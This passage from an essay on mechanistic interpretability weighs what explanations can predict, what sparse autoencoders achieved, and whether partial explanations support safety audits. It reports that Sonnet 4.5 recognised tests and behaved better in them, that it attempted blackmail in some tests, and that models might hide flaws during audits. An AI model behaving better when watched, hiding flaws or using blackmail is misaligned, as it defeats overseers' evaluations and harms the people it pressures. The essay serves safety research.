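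How precisely an analyst must locate a concept depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest some minimum requirements. For a yes-or-no classifier, the learned features can be reversible linear mixtures of the true ones, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing. For steering, it may be enough to find the subspace that holds the concept. Editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual features. Joshi and colleagues leave open which requirements are enough in practice.

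### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs usually needs the third claim, and also the fourth if the outcome depends on how several parts interact. The analyst also needs evidence that the explanation applies to those inputs.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* provides an unusually well-tested case from November 2026. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers at Goodfire found six neurons, in six different layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They then sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the neurons mattered on them. In these six layers, they set groups of neurons to zero at the last word:

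| Neurons set to zero | Median Kullback–Leibler divergence | Average change in the probability of the model's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All 86,016 except the six and four others that rank among the most important neurons on over 20% of prompts | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The explanation correctly predicted the results of these interventions on most of the new prompts. It is less useful for predicting what the intact model will do, because anyone who knows English can predict that a vowel will follow "an". An explanation helps predict behaviour only if it does better than a guess based on past behaviour. The name circuit passed a harder test of this kind when it correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause mistakes the model seldom made otherwise.

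*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an older case that shows how prediction can fail. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months tracing a circuit for one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they changed the format of the task slightly, the parts they had identified performed less well, so the explanation was at least partly specific to the original format.

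### Assurance that a tendency is absent

Establishing all four claims about one circuit is not enough to assure people that a model lacks a harmful tendency. Someone could understand a circuit for honest answers perfectly and still overlook another circuit that produces lies in rare situations. The assurance has to cover every way the model could produce the harmful behaviour, or rest on a search known to find most of them.

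The tests of Sonnet 4.5 show how such an assurance can go wrong. Suppose testers observe no misbehaviour in 300 independent trials. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so the testers could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only where the model behaves as it does in tests. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, even a million trials wouldn't justify that conclusion for ordinary use.

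Steering exposed the problem but did not provide the missing assurance. It only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be above 8%. Some other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the misbehaviours in the tests. A tester who had tried only those vectors might have wrongly concluded that the model behaved well even when it wasn't suspicious.

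### Is full reverse-engineering worth pursuing?

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and weak safeguards. In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, citing recent progress in finding features and tracing circuits, including the attribution graphs for Claude. Amodei also gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. But Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, while even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

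Cammarata's case for neurons offers a different reason for optimism, since a network would be easier to reverse-engineer if its parts were already readable. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand, though they call this a hypothesis.

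*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, proposes a more gradual route through circuit sparsity, which means training models to have few connections. It suggests this could lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. It also concedes that neurons chosen at random from these sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the researchers isolated, so the published circuits are not representative of the whole network.

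Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the goal makes sense. They compare language models to the weather and to living things, which scientists don't explain by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they argue that if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. They admit that a short explanation can capture the main patterns, but expect it to miss the rare cases where simple rules fail, which they consider the most dangerous.

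This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single behaviour. A model's way of choosing between "a" and "an" may be simple even if much else it does is complicated. The argument also doesn't rule out a very long explanation that people search by computer, as they search a large codebase.

The neuron study gives some idea of how common simple explanations are. It searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 neurons and tested them on millions of new prompts. For 10.3% of the prompts, a group accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. The figure fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and to 3.3% for at least twelve of the model's 32. In a smaller comparison, real groups covered 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for groups with shuffled members.

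Some behaviours have simple partial explanations, and chance accounts for only part of the result. But even where an explanation covers twelve layers, the other twenty still contribute to the answer. The study can't show how much more a better search would find, because it examined only the last position in each prompt and may have missed groups that work across several words. Its results so far are compatible with both Amodei's optimism and the doubts of Hendrycks and Hiscott.

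### What sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a "proxy task" to measure progress towards that goal on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its experience with sparse autoencoders was one of the main reasons for the change.

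The team spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. Several designs improved this score, but the researchers couldn't tell what a better score would allow them to do. Practical tasks taught them more:

- They had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would cope better with new kinds of data than an ordinary probe. This turned out to be mostly false.
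- Attempts to make a model unlearn something gave similarly poor results.
- At detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, as AI Frontiers reports.
- They were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as the features for familiar names.

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it was giving autoencoder research lower priority. It mentions one partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which autoencoders made better classifiers for personal information, though not on English-only data. The team recommends using autoencoders for exploration, and building a suitable dataset when the target is already known.

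These results are good evidence against relying on autoencoders to detect or control a known concept, but weaker evidence about whether the features describe the model correctly. A probe trained on labelled examples of harmful messages has an advantage over features learned without those labels, and might perform better even if every feature described the model correctly.

One reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to measuring progress by practical success, arguing that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used. Google DeepMind concedes that this might be true and that its team disagrees about how much open-ended work to do. It also accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one approach among several, provided researchers judge it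 by what it makes possible.

### Does a useful intervention show understanding?

Vilas and colleagues (2024) want interpretability to adopt the standards that cognitive neuroscience developed for mechanistic explanations. By those standards, a successful intervention is only one piece of evidence. Hu and colleagues regard this proposal as a high-level framework and try to provide the missing rules for inferring claims from results.

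Joshi and colleagues take their standard from the statistician's theory of causes. They distinguish three kinds of question, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Do certain activations go together with refusal?
- Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses?
- On this particular request, which the model granted, would a different activation have made it refuse?

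Evidence that answers one kind of question does not answer another. Finding a steering vector that increases refusal shows that researchers can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse. As evidence that it does, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of input, affect little else, and combine with other interventions as the proposed mechanism predicts.

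The third question is easier to answer for a network than for a person, because an analyst can run the same request with and without the change. The remaining difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed, as when separating direct from total effects.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence for them. About half the claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. For example, some papers referred to "the circuit" after showing only that patching changed the output. The share depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this wording may be just convention.

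Google DeepMind describes steering Sonnet 4.5 as an application, doesn't claim that it showed understanding, and says that the researchers' grasp of what was happening was "highly incomplete". It does hold that a successful prediction can show understanding, for instance when researchers correctly predict that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Its disagreement with Joshi and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first appears, and is about how to tell whether a success will carry over to new conditions. Google DeepMind relies on repeated testing, including deliberate attempts to find cases where success on the proxy task doesn't bring success on the real goal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state beforehand which assumptions would leave only one explanation.

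In experiments by Sutter and colleagues and by Hewitt, trained directions gave researchers reliable control over the models without revealing a rule that the models normally follow. These results support Joshi's warning about steering.

It is less clear that formal conditions predict failures better than testing does. Joshi and colleagues say that autoencoder probes performed poorly on new data because the training data didn't determine which features should generalise. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the probes had failed. A more convincing test would use the conditions to predict which of several probes will fail, and then try the probes on new data.

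### Can partial explanations support assurance?

Hendrycks and Hiscott would mostly say no, because the cases a partial explanation omits are the ones most likely to cause harm. They prefer patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to make a model more honest or harder to manipulate. But such a pattern is also a partial description, and successfully controlling a model with it doesn't show that nothing harmful remains.

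Nanda thinks models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that one isn't deceptive. Amodei's check-up requires only a high probability of finding problems, not a guarantee. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, an announcement from November 2026, reports a similar view from the survey team, that understanding a model doesn't make it safe by itself but can help researchers find hidden behaviours and correct them.

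A little arithmetic shows how an incomplete search can still provide some assurance. Suppose that a share $p$ of models has a certain harmful tendency, and that an audit finds it in a share $d$ of those models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has the tendency is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If 10% of models have the tendency and the audit finds 80% of the cases, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 2.2%. If the audit finds only 30%, the probability is still about 7.2%. The auditors need a good estimate of $d$, the share of cases the audit finds, but they don't need to understand the whole model.

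Exercises with planted flaws, like Anthropic's, are the natural way to estimate an audit's chance of finding a flaw. The estimate would be too high if flaws that arise in ordinary training are harder to find than planted ones, if the blue teams have clues that real auditors lack, or if a model can hide a flaw when it recognises an audit, as Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests suggests it might. Repeating an audit helps only if the second attempt can find what the first missed. An audit based on one kind of feature or circuit might miss the same flaw every time, so auditors have good reason to combine it with methods that don't depend on the model's internals.
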